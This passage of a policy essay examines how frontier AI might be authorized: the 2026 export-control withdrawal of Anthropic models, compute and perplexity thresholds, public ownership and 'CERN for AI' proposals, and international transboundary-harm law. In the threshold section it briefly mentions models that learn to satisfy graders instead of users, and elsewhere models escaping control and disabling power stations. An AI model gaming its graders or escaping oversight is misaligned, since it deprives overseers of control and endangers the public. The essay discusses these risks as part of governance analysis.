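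### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same technology, but only Fable is open to the public. On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both, citing national security. Export controls normally restrict sales abroad, but they can also cover foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

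After two weeks, the government partly relented and let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) gives the sequence). On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exporting the models no longer required a licence, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

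Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, because that depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. The government may have had excellent reasons, but compared with a licence under a statute, the procedure gave outsiders almost nothing to judge it by.

Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the government published no technical finding that anyone could use to check whether the danger existed or had ended. An export rule that applies to foreign nationals is also an odd way to control a dangerous model, since an American could misuse it too. Bullock says the decision gave the company no due process. Neither Anthropic nor anyone who feared the models had a public hearing. An appeal would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, though the company could still have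 brought a constitutional claim.

These gaps also encouraged suspicion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military use. Outsiders could not check this because there were no written reasons to compare with the evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

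The FRONTIER Act would have let the government act just as quickly, and speed is the best defence of what it did, since a long hearing is no help against a model that criminals are already using. The episode lasted 18 days, and a provisional order under the Act can last 45. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order, send it to Congress and defend it if Anthropic asked for a hearing. He would also have had to conclude that the danger was catastrophic and imminent, which the June order did not require.

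Lutnick's letter removed an export restriction, and Anthropic went back to deciding for itself whether to offer the models. The letter did not authorize the models' risks the way a nuclear licence authorizes a reactor's. The government had shown that it could stop a frontier AI developer, but it had not said what danger it would accept on the public's behalf.

| Regime | Legal source | Standard | Burden of proof | Review | Sanction |
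|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed 2025) | Federal bill | Take part in government tests, with no pass mark | Developer must take part | Federal courts | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed 2026) | Federal bill | For audits, benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for a stop, imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, for a stop | Agency hearing, then federal courts | Up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order |
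| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Draft federal bill | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | Department of Commerce | Judge decides before any stop | Court order against the model |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Developer, to rebut the presumption of risk; Commission, to fine | EU courts | Market restriction, or fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
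| California's SB 53 | State statute | Publish and follow the company's own framework | State | State courts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | State statute | Much the same as California's | State | State courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US voluntary framework | Executive order | Unpublished | Unclear | None announced | None, officially |
| June 2026 withdrawal | Export control law | National security | None on the government in advance | Very limited | Civil and criminal penalties |

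### What should a licence measure?

A regulator licensing AI models would need to tell dangerous ones from harmless ones. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will escape or help someone build a weapon. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computing used to train a model as a substitute for a direct measure of risk. Belfield explains that this figure is available before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But the case for using it assumes that better models will keep needing more computing, and Belfield warned that it would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods.

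In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The FRONTIER Act might therefore not treat such models as frontier models, although it counts later rounds of training towards the total, which could bring some of them above the threshold.

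The bill makes this problem worse by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers halve the computing they need each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a quarter of that in two years and be just as dangerous. The Secretary could not use the bill's emergency power against a model below the threshold, and might have to rely on export controls again. The European design is better because its threshold is lower and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

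On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, then:

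loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

The model had a perplexity of about four, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which usually goes with greater ability. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they would help its competitors. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that each promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

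A limit based on measured ability has a clear advantage over one based on counting operations, because a model cannot stay under it merely by reaching the same ability with less computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for such a measure and quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right but considers it much better than computing alone. The limits might also matter sooner than legislators expect. METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

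Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but identified serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant, so two models with a perplexity of 4 could differ enormously in what they can do. Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

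The last objection is the most serious. A limit on how much explosive a factory may store limits the damage from an explosion, even though it does not measure the chance of one. It works because the owner cannot easily make a small stock more powerful. An AI company, however, can use reinforcement learning to make a model more capable while staying within a limit on perplexity. Reinforcement learning may also be the stage at which a model learns to satisfy its graders instead of its users, so a limit on perplexity alone could encourage the training that worries safety researchers most.

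Kaplan does not reject loss altogether, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could check it midway through development, between approving training and approving release. This would help with models that companies never sell. Anthropic's published figures included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last was considerably more capable than anything the company had released. A regulator that waited for a release would not have examined any of them.

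Under Pachocki's proposal, the companies would adopt the limits themselves, which is self-regulation even if the figures are public. A legislature could give the limits legal force and add tests of what each model can do after reinforcement learning. It could treat a high score on any measure as a reason for an official to examine the model, without taking a low score as proof of safety. The official would still have to decide how much danger to accept, because measuring a model's ability doesn't settle that.

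## Would public ownership of frontier AI solve the problem?

Even a strict licence leaves a company in charge of its models, with a reason to interpret ambiguous test results in its own favour. If the public owned the models, no shareholder would profit from a launch, and officials could read the test results for themselves. In 2026, the idea appealed to politicians who agree about little else. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump had come close to the view of left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. But public ownership can mean anything from a government holding a few shares in a company to a laboratory founded by treaty.

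### From a few shares to a takeover

TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026) describes how the writer Tyler Cosgrove ranks American nationalizations by strength, from a minority stake to full government operation. So far, discussion in Washington has mostly been about minority stakes. In June 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take small stakes in AI companies, making the public partners in the business. "It would make 'em rich," he said, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

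A month later, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman wanted every leading American AI company to give the government 5 per cent of its shares (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Morin (2026) adds that the shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which has paid every resident yearly from oil royalties since 1982. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. The hosts of CFR's podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* wondered whether Altman was also hoping to befriend the president or win government contracts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced such a deal by early December.

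A 5 per cent stake would give the public almost no control over how much danger the companies create. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, and Anthropic's founders can outvote all its ordinary shareholders. The fund would gain one useful right, to sue over the directors' duty to the people their company affects, because its stake in a public benefit corporation would be large enough. But an American fund would have little reason to sue on behalf of people abroad, such as the farmer in Bolivia.

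The stake would also make the government an owner of companies it is supposed to regulate, a conflict that *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised at the time. If officials suspended a model and OpenAI lost a fifth of its value, the fund would lose about $8.5 billion. This conflict is easy to overstate, since the government already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent and loses revenue when they fall. But the tax applies to all companies, while the shares would give officials a reason to protect the companies in the fund from newer rivals. Yearly payments to voters would give them a reason to dislike caution too.

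The US government has already bought into other industries, including chipmaking, mining and quantum computing, and some companies gave up shares for federal money that was originally supposed to come without that condition (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). Ehsan's *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (2026) found that no agency publishes an official list of these holdings, so Americans cannot easily learn what they own, let alone influence it.

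A government can also ask for a veto instead of a large stake. In 2025, the U.S. government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president block decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI company could let officials block a training run or a release. This would give the government real control, much as a licence would, but a share agreement need not include a published standard, a hearing or a right of appeal.

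A publicly owned laboratory would go further. The Department of Energy could own the computers and the models and hire a company to run them, as it does at Brookhaven. The nearest step so far is the Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025 that integrates AI into national energy and science programmes, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. It leaves the companies' models in private hands.

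The strongest national option is a single project that absorbs the work of all the leading companies. Buying OpenAI at its March valuation and Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected would together cost more than $2.3 trillion. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the companies instead. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, and in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he proposes leaving the owners with "$20 and bus fare". A court would probably stop this, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

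The US government may be able to stop private companies from training frontier AI without nationalizing them. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, the president can make companies accept contracts that national defence requires and can control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that a government project could use these powers to claim most of the available computing, which would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere. Lawyers dispute whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts. In early 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that he could invoke the Act against Anthropic.

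### What "CERN for AI" means

Many people who want a public project but distrust a national one call for a "CERN for AI". The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use this label. It found that the label could mean a publicly funded counterweight to the companies, an international institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build frontier models. This summary comes from a comment, written with Claude, on the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, so its categories may be looser than the institute's own.

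The phrase "CERN for AI" is also used for other kinds of project. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, from a European network of AI researchers, calls for publicly owned research infrastructure, an idea the network has promoted since 2018. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American nonprofit, uses the phrase for a project that would carry out frontier training in one facility, while a separate international agency checked compliance with the rules elsewhere. A joint frontier laboratory might impose as much risk as OpenAI does, whereas a testing institute would impose hardly any. A politician's promise of a CERN for AI therefore leaves unclear which kind of project the public would fund.

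CERN's founding treaty also confines it to pure science, whereas frontier models have obvious military and commercial uses. Belfield therefore thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers to compare an AI project with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies.

### A European laboratory

In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a CERN for AI in her political guidelines (Center for Future Generations, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path*, 2024). The centre, a think tank in Brussels, then worked out what the institution might look like. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the first three years would cost €30 billion to €35 billion, with most of the money coming from the EU, member countries and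 companies.

The laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable, scale up the methods that worked, develop applications and improve hardware. Part of it would follow the American defence research agency ARPA, whose programme directors have great freedom to choose and fund outside teams. The rest would do its research in-house, because sensitive projects need tighter security and closer cooperation.

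Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. One expert board would check whether the work still served the mission, and another would advise on scaling and releasing models. The first members would be EU states, neighbouring states and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at different levels, so the laboratory could grow without sharing its most sensitive technology with every member. Lawyers the centre consulted thought the laboratory could be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that EU treaties already allow.

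A German voter would have roughly the same indirect say in this laboratory as in CERN. But the design mainly addresses an economic worry, that Europe depends on American technology that its hospitals and manufacturers do not fully trust. The budget is also small for a frontier laboratory, at less than €12 billion a year, a small fraction of Anthropic's computing bill. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively little money, and that new training methods give latecomers a chance.

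The LessWrong post predicts that such a laboratory would stay two or three generations behind. In a 2026 comment on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, someone who co-wrote one "CERN for AI" proposal said they had moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete at the frontier. A laboratory that trails the companies adds little danger of its own, but it leaves decisions about the most dangerous models to companies in California.

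The EU has so far provided money but has not created an institution. In February 2025, von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU funding for a partnership called InvestAI. *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) reports that Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations called the amount very promising but asked where the facilities would be and how they would be run.

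### Miles Brundage's merged project

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries gradually combine their frontier work in one civilian project. He argues that everyone is exposed to the dangers of superhuman AI and therefore deserves a share of its benefits. In his view, neither a company seeking profit nor a government pursuing its own national interest should build the most dangerous systems. His argument is close to Hansson's rule about fair exchanges of risk, but adds that the project should answer to all of humanity.

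Brundage's plan has four steps:

1. The partners design chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable governments' spies.
2. They pool their safety research, test each other's models and agree on conditions for going further.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the results, through direct access to the AI, weaker versions of it, or discoveries it makes.

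He puts security and safety first because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the project built. He acknowledges that the steps would overlap.

In the second step, experts, governments and the public would discuss how much danger to accept. Brundage asks, for example, whether people should accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of ability. If the catastrophe were extinction, the risk would be the same as the invented machine's, with 8,000 expected deaths. He wants the question settled publicly, which goes further than anything CERN's Council did before it approved the Large Hadron Collider.

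Brundage acknowledges that the third step is the most dangerous. He expects progress to speed up, because the project would have more computing power than any one company and would combine discoveries that rivals now hide from each other. The merger would remove the pressure to hurry but make faster progress possible, so its safety would depend on whether the leaders used their advantage to wait.

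To avoid concentrating power, Brundage proposes "decentralized decision-making over centralized capabilities". The computers could be in a few places while many people decided how to use them. Higher-stakes decisions would need agreement from a wider group, much as American states must ratify changes to the Constitution. He suggests that randomly selected people make some decisions, because a government or company with its own secret project might vote to slow the joint one down. The people selected would have a stake only in humanity's survival. This is a better reason for a lottery than the one Volokh criticized in Cordelli's proposal.

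Brundage is unsure what to do about military uses, leaves open how partners would sell what they invented together, and concedes that the project might become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He offers the companies a practical reason to join, since governments might otherwise nationalize them or regulate them out of existence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has expressed a similar hope. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him saying at Davos in January that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as the most advanced AI came near. Asked whether he would support a pause if all the other companies agreed, he replied, "I think so."

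### An alliance that Washington leads

Belfield's September 2024 design is less universal. The United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies would share the cost of building enormous computing clusters and training frontier models on them. A pilot would train one model under strict testing. If it succeeded, the partnership would build the next generation of clusters and absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would give the partnership priority and might eventually sell their best chips only to it.

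The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. The allies have bargaining power because a Dutch company makes essential chipmaking machines and a Taiwanese one makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield still expects the American government to make the decisions, since a voting system might produce deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States. The allies could raise objections and leave.

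To compare this partnership with the alternatives, Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven criteria, where 1 is best and 3 is worst:

| Criterion | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept the process, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no use of advanced AI before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
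| Non-adversarial: no reckless race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: low risk of provoking conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by those in control | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgment, and he says that AI governance researchers have not reached a consensus on these questions. Ranks also do not show how far apart two projects are. In his table, the national project ranks above the companies on three criteria and below them on four.

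Belfield ranks the companies lowest on legitimacy because private individuals would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that the benefits would be shared. A national project would have the backing of one government, and the allied partnership would have the backing of several democratically accountable ones. The feasibility ranking is the reverse, largely because any government that has to agree can refuse. The companies already exist, while a national project would have to buy or override them, and the partnership would have to do the same while satisfying a dozen governments.

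The partnership's top rank for legitimacy looks too generous given how the partnership would make decisions. Germany could only complain or withdraw from Belfield's partnership, whereas its delegates to CERN vote on the programme. Belfield also defines legitimacy partly by whether people accept the process and whether benefits spread widely, and neither gives anyone the right to decide. The threat of withdrawal still gives members some influence. A project that needed Dutch machines and Canadian electricity could not easily ignore the governments that supplied them, and it would have to tell them when it was training a model, which a purely national project could hide.

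### One project instead of a race

Merging the companies would make it easier to take time over safety. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵), so a single project could be four times as dangerous as any one company and still reduce the total risk. But if the five risks share a cause, as the risks of successive releases may, the total is closer to 2 per cent and a merger would remove little of it.

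A national project would end the race among a country's own companies, but not the race with other countries. Belfield expects other states to fear that the project's owner would use advanced AI against them, and to respond by racing harder or threatening force. He therefore ranks a national project below the companies on both racing and the threat of force. Brundage thinks a merged project would need a very large lead, so that no rival could catch up by ignoring safety.

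The security argument for public ownership is stronger. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government can require background checks that a private employer could not lawfully demand. It can also make people work in sealed rooms without their phones, though many researchers would leave. Even then, secrets can escape, as they did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the Manhattan Project's work to the Soviet Union despite General Groves's precautions.

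The most serious drawback is that the same government would build the models and decide whether they were safe enough. The FRONTIER Act would offer little protection, because it exempts the federal government's lawful activities. People living near the laboratory would face the same difficulty in suing that defeated critics of the Brookhaven collider. Europe's version has a milder form of the problem, because the EU would help found the laboratory while the Commission enforced the AI Act.

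Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find, as it did at Hanford, and Belfield adds that it distorts what officials believe. He blames it for several Cold War panics, including the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which encouraged an arms race. An AI project that nobody could openly criticize might likewise hurry to overtake a rival that was behind.

### Who could stop the owner?

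A government that owned the most capable AI could use it to watch its opponents, influence elections or replace officials who would refuse an unlawful order. Belfield ranks a national project as the most prone to misuse because it concentrates power. This undermines the main argument for public ownership, which is that voters can remove the people in charge. A government that used the project to stay in office would lose the authority that justified its control of the project.

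Private ownership can block some government uses of AI. In a 2026 dispute with the Department of Defense, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. In a government laboratory, individual employees would have had to refuse, at the risk of their jobs. Ackerman worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalizing them would give the same officials the technology directly. A friendly government might also hand it to a hostile successor. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are considering how to use the government's shareholdings for their goals after the 2028 election.

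Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) observes that every revolution in information technology has brought calls for political control, always with the same arguments. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls but not to dismiss them, since the arguments might be right about one technology and wrong about another. Nuclear power partly supports Thierer, since Congress gave up the government's monopoly on it after only eight years.

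Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should take over AI development, but proposes safeguards in case it does. Staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a training run grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed certain dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with their managers could raise objections through a channel required to resolve them, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the objection.

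The project would also need rules for stopping. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe before passing certain checkpoints. A team separate from the people managing the risk would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Another team would plan for crises such as the theft of a model, a foreign military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

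The most important safeguard is a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or reject key decisions, including whether to train a new model. This would be a large improvement on the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons plants, which can only make recommendations. The new board would, in effect, license the government's own laboratory. But its independence would be hard to protect. Trump dismissed a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, and a president who badly wanted a new model would have even more reason to dismiss a board member who opposed it. The experts would also need to have less of a stake in the results than the physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider.

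Belfield suggests whistleblower protections and strong oversight by Congress and the courts. These measures would help reveal abuses, but legislators can act on what they learn only if the government still obeys them. Brundage's idea of dividing control among many countries would better protect against abuse by one president, though it would also give each government another chance to block the project.

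### What ownership adds to a licence

Public ownership does have some advantages over a strict licence. A regulator can refuse a dangerous model but cannot make a company build a safer one, whereas an owner can decide what to build. A public laboratory could concentrate on narrow medical systems and leave general-purpose models alone. It could also wait for a year without pressure from shareholders, provided the legislature kept funding it.

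Public ownership also answers the part of Cordelli's objection that a licence does not, because the people who interpret doubtful results would no longer work for an employer that profits from a generous reading. Public employees have ambitions too, and a president may want a launch as badly as any investor, but an official who gave in to either pressure would at least be violating the duties of her office.

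The other benefits do not require public ownership. A government could share the gains through taxes. A licence could require companies to share useful discoveries and to meet the level of security that Belfield hopes to get from a state project. Government agencies could help the companies meet it.

Public ownership makes enforcement harder, since regulators hesitate to punish other public bodies and cannot easily threaten to close them. A public laboratory therefore has a better claim to impose catastrophic risk than a licensed company only if a separate body can refuse it permission. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, runs nuclear reactors under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as private utilities do. Without such a regulator, a nationalized OpenAI would still judge its own safety and would be harder to sue.

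The order in which a government introduces licensing and starts a national project therefore matters. A licensing body set up for private companies could later supervise a public laboratory as well. A national project that began without outside supervision might never accept it, as the Department of Energy's long history of self-regulation suggests.

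## Can any state authorize a risk to the whole world?

A regulator with the power to stop both companies and public laboratories would still belong to one country or a group of countries. If the US Congress created such a body and it approved a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would be acting in the name of about 340 million people, roughly 4 per cent of those in danger, and the farmer in Bolivia would be no better represented than before.

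A parliament can permit risks to its own citizens because it acts in their name and they can vote it out, but neither is true of foreigners. CERN's Council represents more people, but only those of its 25 member states. A treaty between all governments would come closest to representing everyone alive, though many governments do not represent their own people well. People not yet born would also bear the risk, and they have not elected any government.

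### The all-affected principle

The Roman emperor Justinian's law code contained the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Political theorists now call a version of this the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, define it as the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also saw that it could extend voting rights beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

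The principle is hard to apply because "affected" can mean several things. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) distinguishes people who are actually, probably and possibly affected. If only those actually affected may vote, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the decision has had its effects. The philosopher Robert Goodin therefore includes everyone a decision might affect, which in practice means giving almost everyone a vote on almost everything. According to *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, this is the only coherent reading, but it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding a democracy's boundaries.

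Much of this trouble doesn't arise with a global catastrophic risk. The machine exposes everyone to danger as soon as it starts, whatever happens afterwards, so the people affected are the world's whole population. Their interest in staying alive is also hard to dismiss as trivial.

The political theorist Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, answers three versions of the objection that the principle is unworkable:

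- **Larger electorates weaken democracy.** Ties between citizens become thinner, and each vote counts for almost nothing. Warren replies that a global body could deal with a single issue, as some treaty organizations do, and leave the rest to existing governments.
- **The principle threatens personal freedom.** Robert Nozick imagined several suitors who all want to marry the same woman. Her choice affects them deeply, but it gives them no right to vote on it. Warren replies that the principle protects people's essential interest in running their own lives, which here is hers.
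- **It would require a world government.** Warren replies that people can have influence without a vote, for example through legal standing, public argument or groups that represent them.

A company's freedom to do research differs from the woman's freedom to choose a husband, because the suitors had no right to marry her, while the farmer has a right not to be killed. Warren's third reply is less helpful for a catastrophic risk. A right to be heard may be enough when a foreign government changes its trade policy, but here it leaves the decision about the farmer's life with somebody else.

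Under a rival view, the all-subjected principle, only people whom a state can coerce through its laws get a say. This explains why Americans vote on American taxes and Bolivians do not. But it also has the odd result that a Bolivian who might die from the machine gets no say, while an American who might have to pay for it does.

Future people are a harder problem for the all-affected principle because they cannot be consulted. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we cannot affect people several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the principle. A common reason for this view is that almost any large decision changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. People born into a damaged world would not have existed in a better one, so the damage did not make them worse off. Even if this is right, it only answers the complaint that nobody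 consulted them. A government can still count the loss of all later generations as a harm without claiming anyone's consent.

Even if no state can speak for the whole world, forbidding states to permit any danger to it would be too strict, since that would rule out air travel, which spreads diseases, and coal, which warms the climate. A more moderate view is that a state may permit a danger to foreigners only if it limits the danger strictly, counts foreign lives as heavily as its own citizens', consults the people exposed and answers to them afterwards. International law already contains some of these conditions. A state needs much less justification to ban a dangerous experiment at home, because the ban puts nobody abroad at risk from the experiment.

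### Rockets and falling satellites

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (reprinted in United Nations, 2002), states bear international responsibility for their companies' activities in space, just as they do for those of their own space agencies. Companies need a state's "authorization and continuing supervision" for these activities, so a company cannot lawfully launch a rocket solely on its own authority. When an international organization operates in space, both the organization and its members that have joined the treaty are responsible.

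The Liability Convention of 1972 adds a duty to pay compensation. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. For damage in space, it is liable only if it was at fault. A launching state is any state that launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the territory or facility. If there are several, the injured country can claim the full amount from any one of them.

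Governments bring the claims. A state normally has one year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If another year passes without a settlement, either side can demand a three-member commission, with one member from each side and a chairman they choose together. The commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound by it. Otherwise it is a recommendation. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981.

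Under these rules, a state would be liable if a rocket fell on the farmer's house. But only a government could bring a claim for her under the Convention, and it might drop the claim to preserve good relations. The treaty also gives her no say before the launch. It requires states to consult each other when a planned activity might interfere with others' work in space, but not when it might endanger people on the ground.

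Compensation would be difficult even for minor harms from AI. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The dispute raised the question of which country's courts and laws should govern it. Tran examines strict liability and shared compensation funds as models for AI, but doubts that countries competing over AI will agree on them, and so does not propose a particular institution.

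A rule for AI like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would be more useful than compensation for preventing a catastrophe. It would make the United States as answerable to other countries for OpenAI as for its own national laboratories, so a government could no longer treat a company's dangerous work as a private matter.

### The 2001 articles on transboundary harm

In 2001, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, adopted 19 articles on hazardous activities whose effects cross borders. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), covers lawful activities that could do significant physical harm in another country. It explicitly includes a low probability of disastrous harm, so the one-in-a-million machine would qualify. The state where the machine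 stood would have to:

1. require authorization before anyone switched it on, or review it if it was already running
2. base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad
3. send the assessment to the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies
4. consult any country that asked and look for a fair solution.

The states involved would also have to inform the people in danger and find out their views. A country that suspected a danger but had received no notice could demand an explanation. During the talks, it could ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, for the work to stop for a reasonable period.

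But if the talks failed, the state could still authorize the machine, provided it took the other countries' interests into account. The International Law Commission (2001) states in its commentary that affected countries have no right to veto an activity. Giving each of more than 190 countries a veto would recreate the stalemate that Hansson described among neighbours. Without vetoes, though, the state that wants the machine also decides whether to authorize it. The articles contain no intermediate rule, such as the two-thirds majority that CERN's Council needs to approve a new programme.

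The state must act with due diligence, meaning the care expected of a good government, and must take more care when the danger is greater. The commission cites the dispute over the *Alabama*, a warship built in Britain that fought for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators replied that a government also has a duty to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse a disaster by saying it had no law on frontier AI.

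It is doubtful that the articles cover AI at all, because they apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences. The commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy. It explains that the harm must result from the activity's own physical character and not from a later policy decision. For example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in war.

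A model that helps a terrorist make a virus looks more like the weapons used in war, since somebody else decides to use it. A model that escapes its developer's control and disables power stations looks more like the exploding stockpile, but it acts through software, and a government could argue that this is not the physical link the commission meant. A collider that might destroy the Earth easily meets the requirement of a physical link.

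States may also withhold information that is vital to national security or would reveal industrial secrets, but they must cooperate in good faith and share as much as they can. A government would probably try to apply this exception to most of the information foreigners would need about a frontier model.

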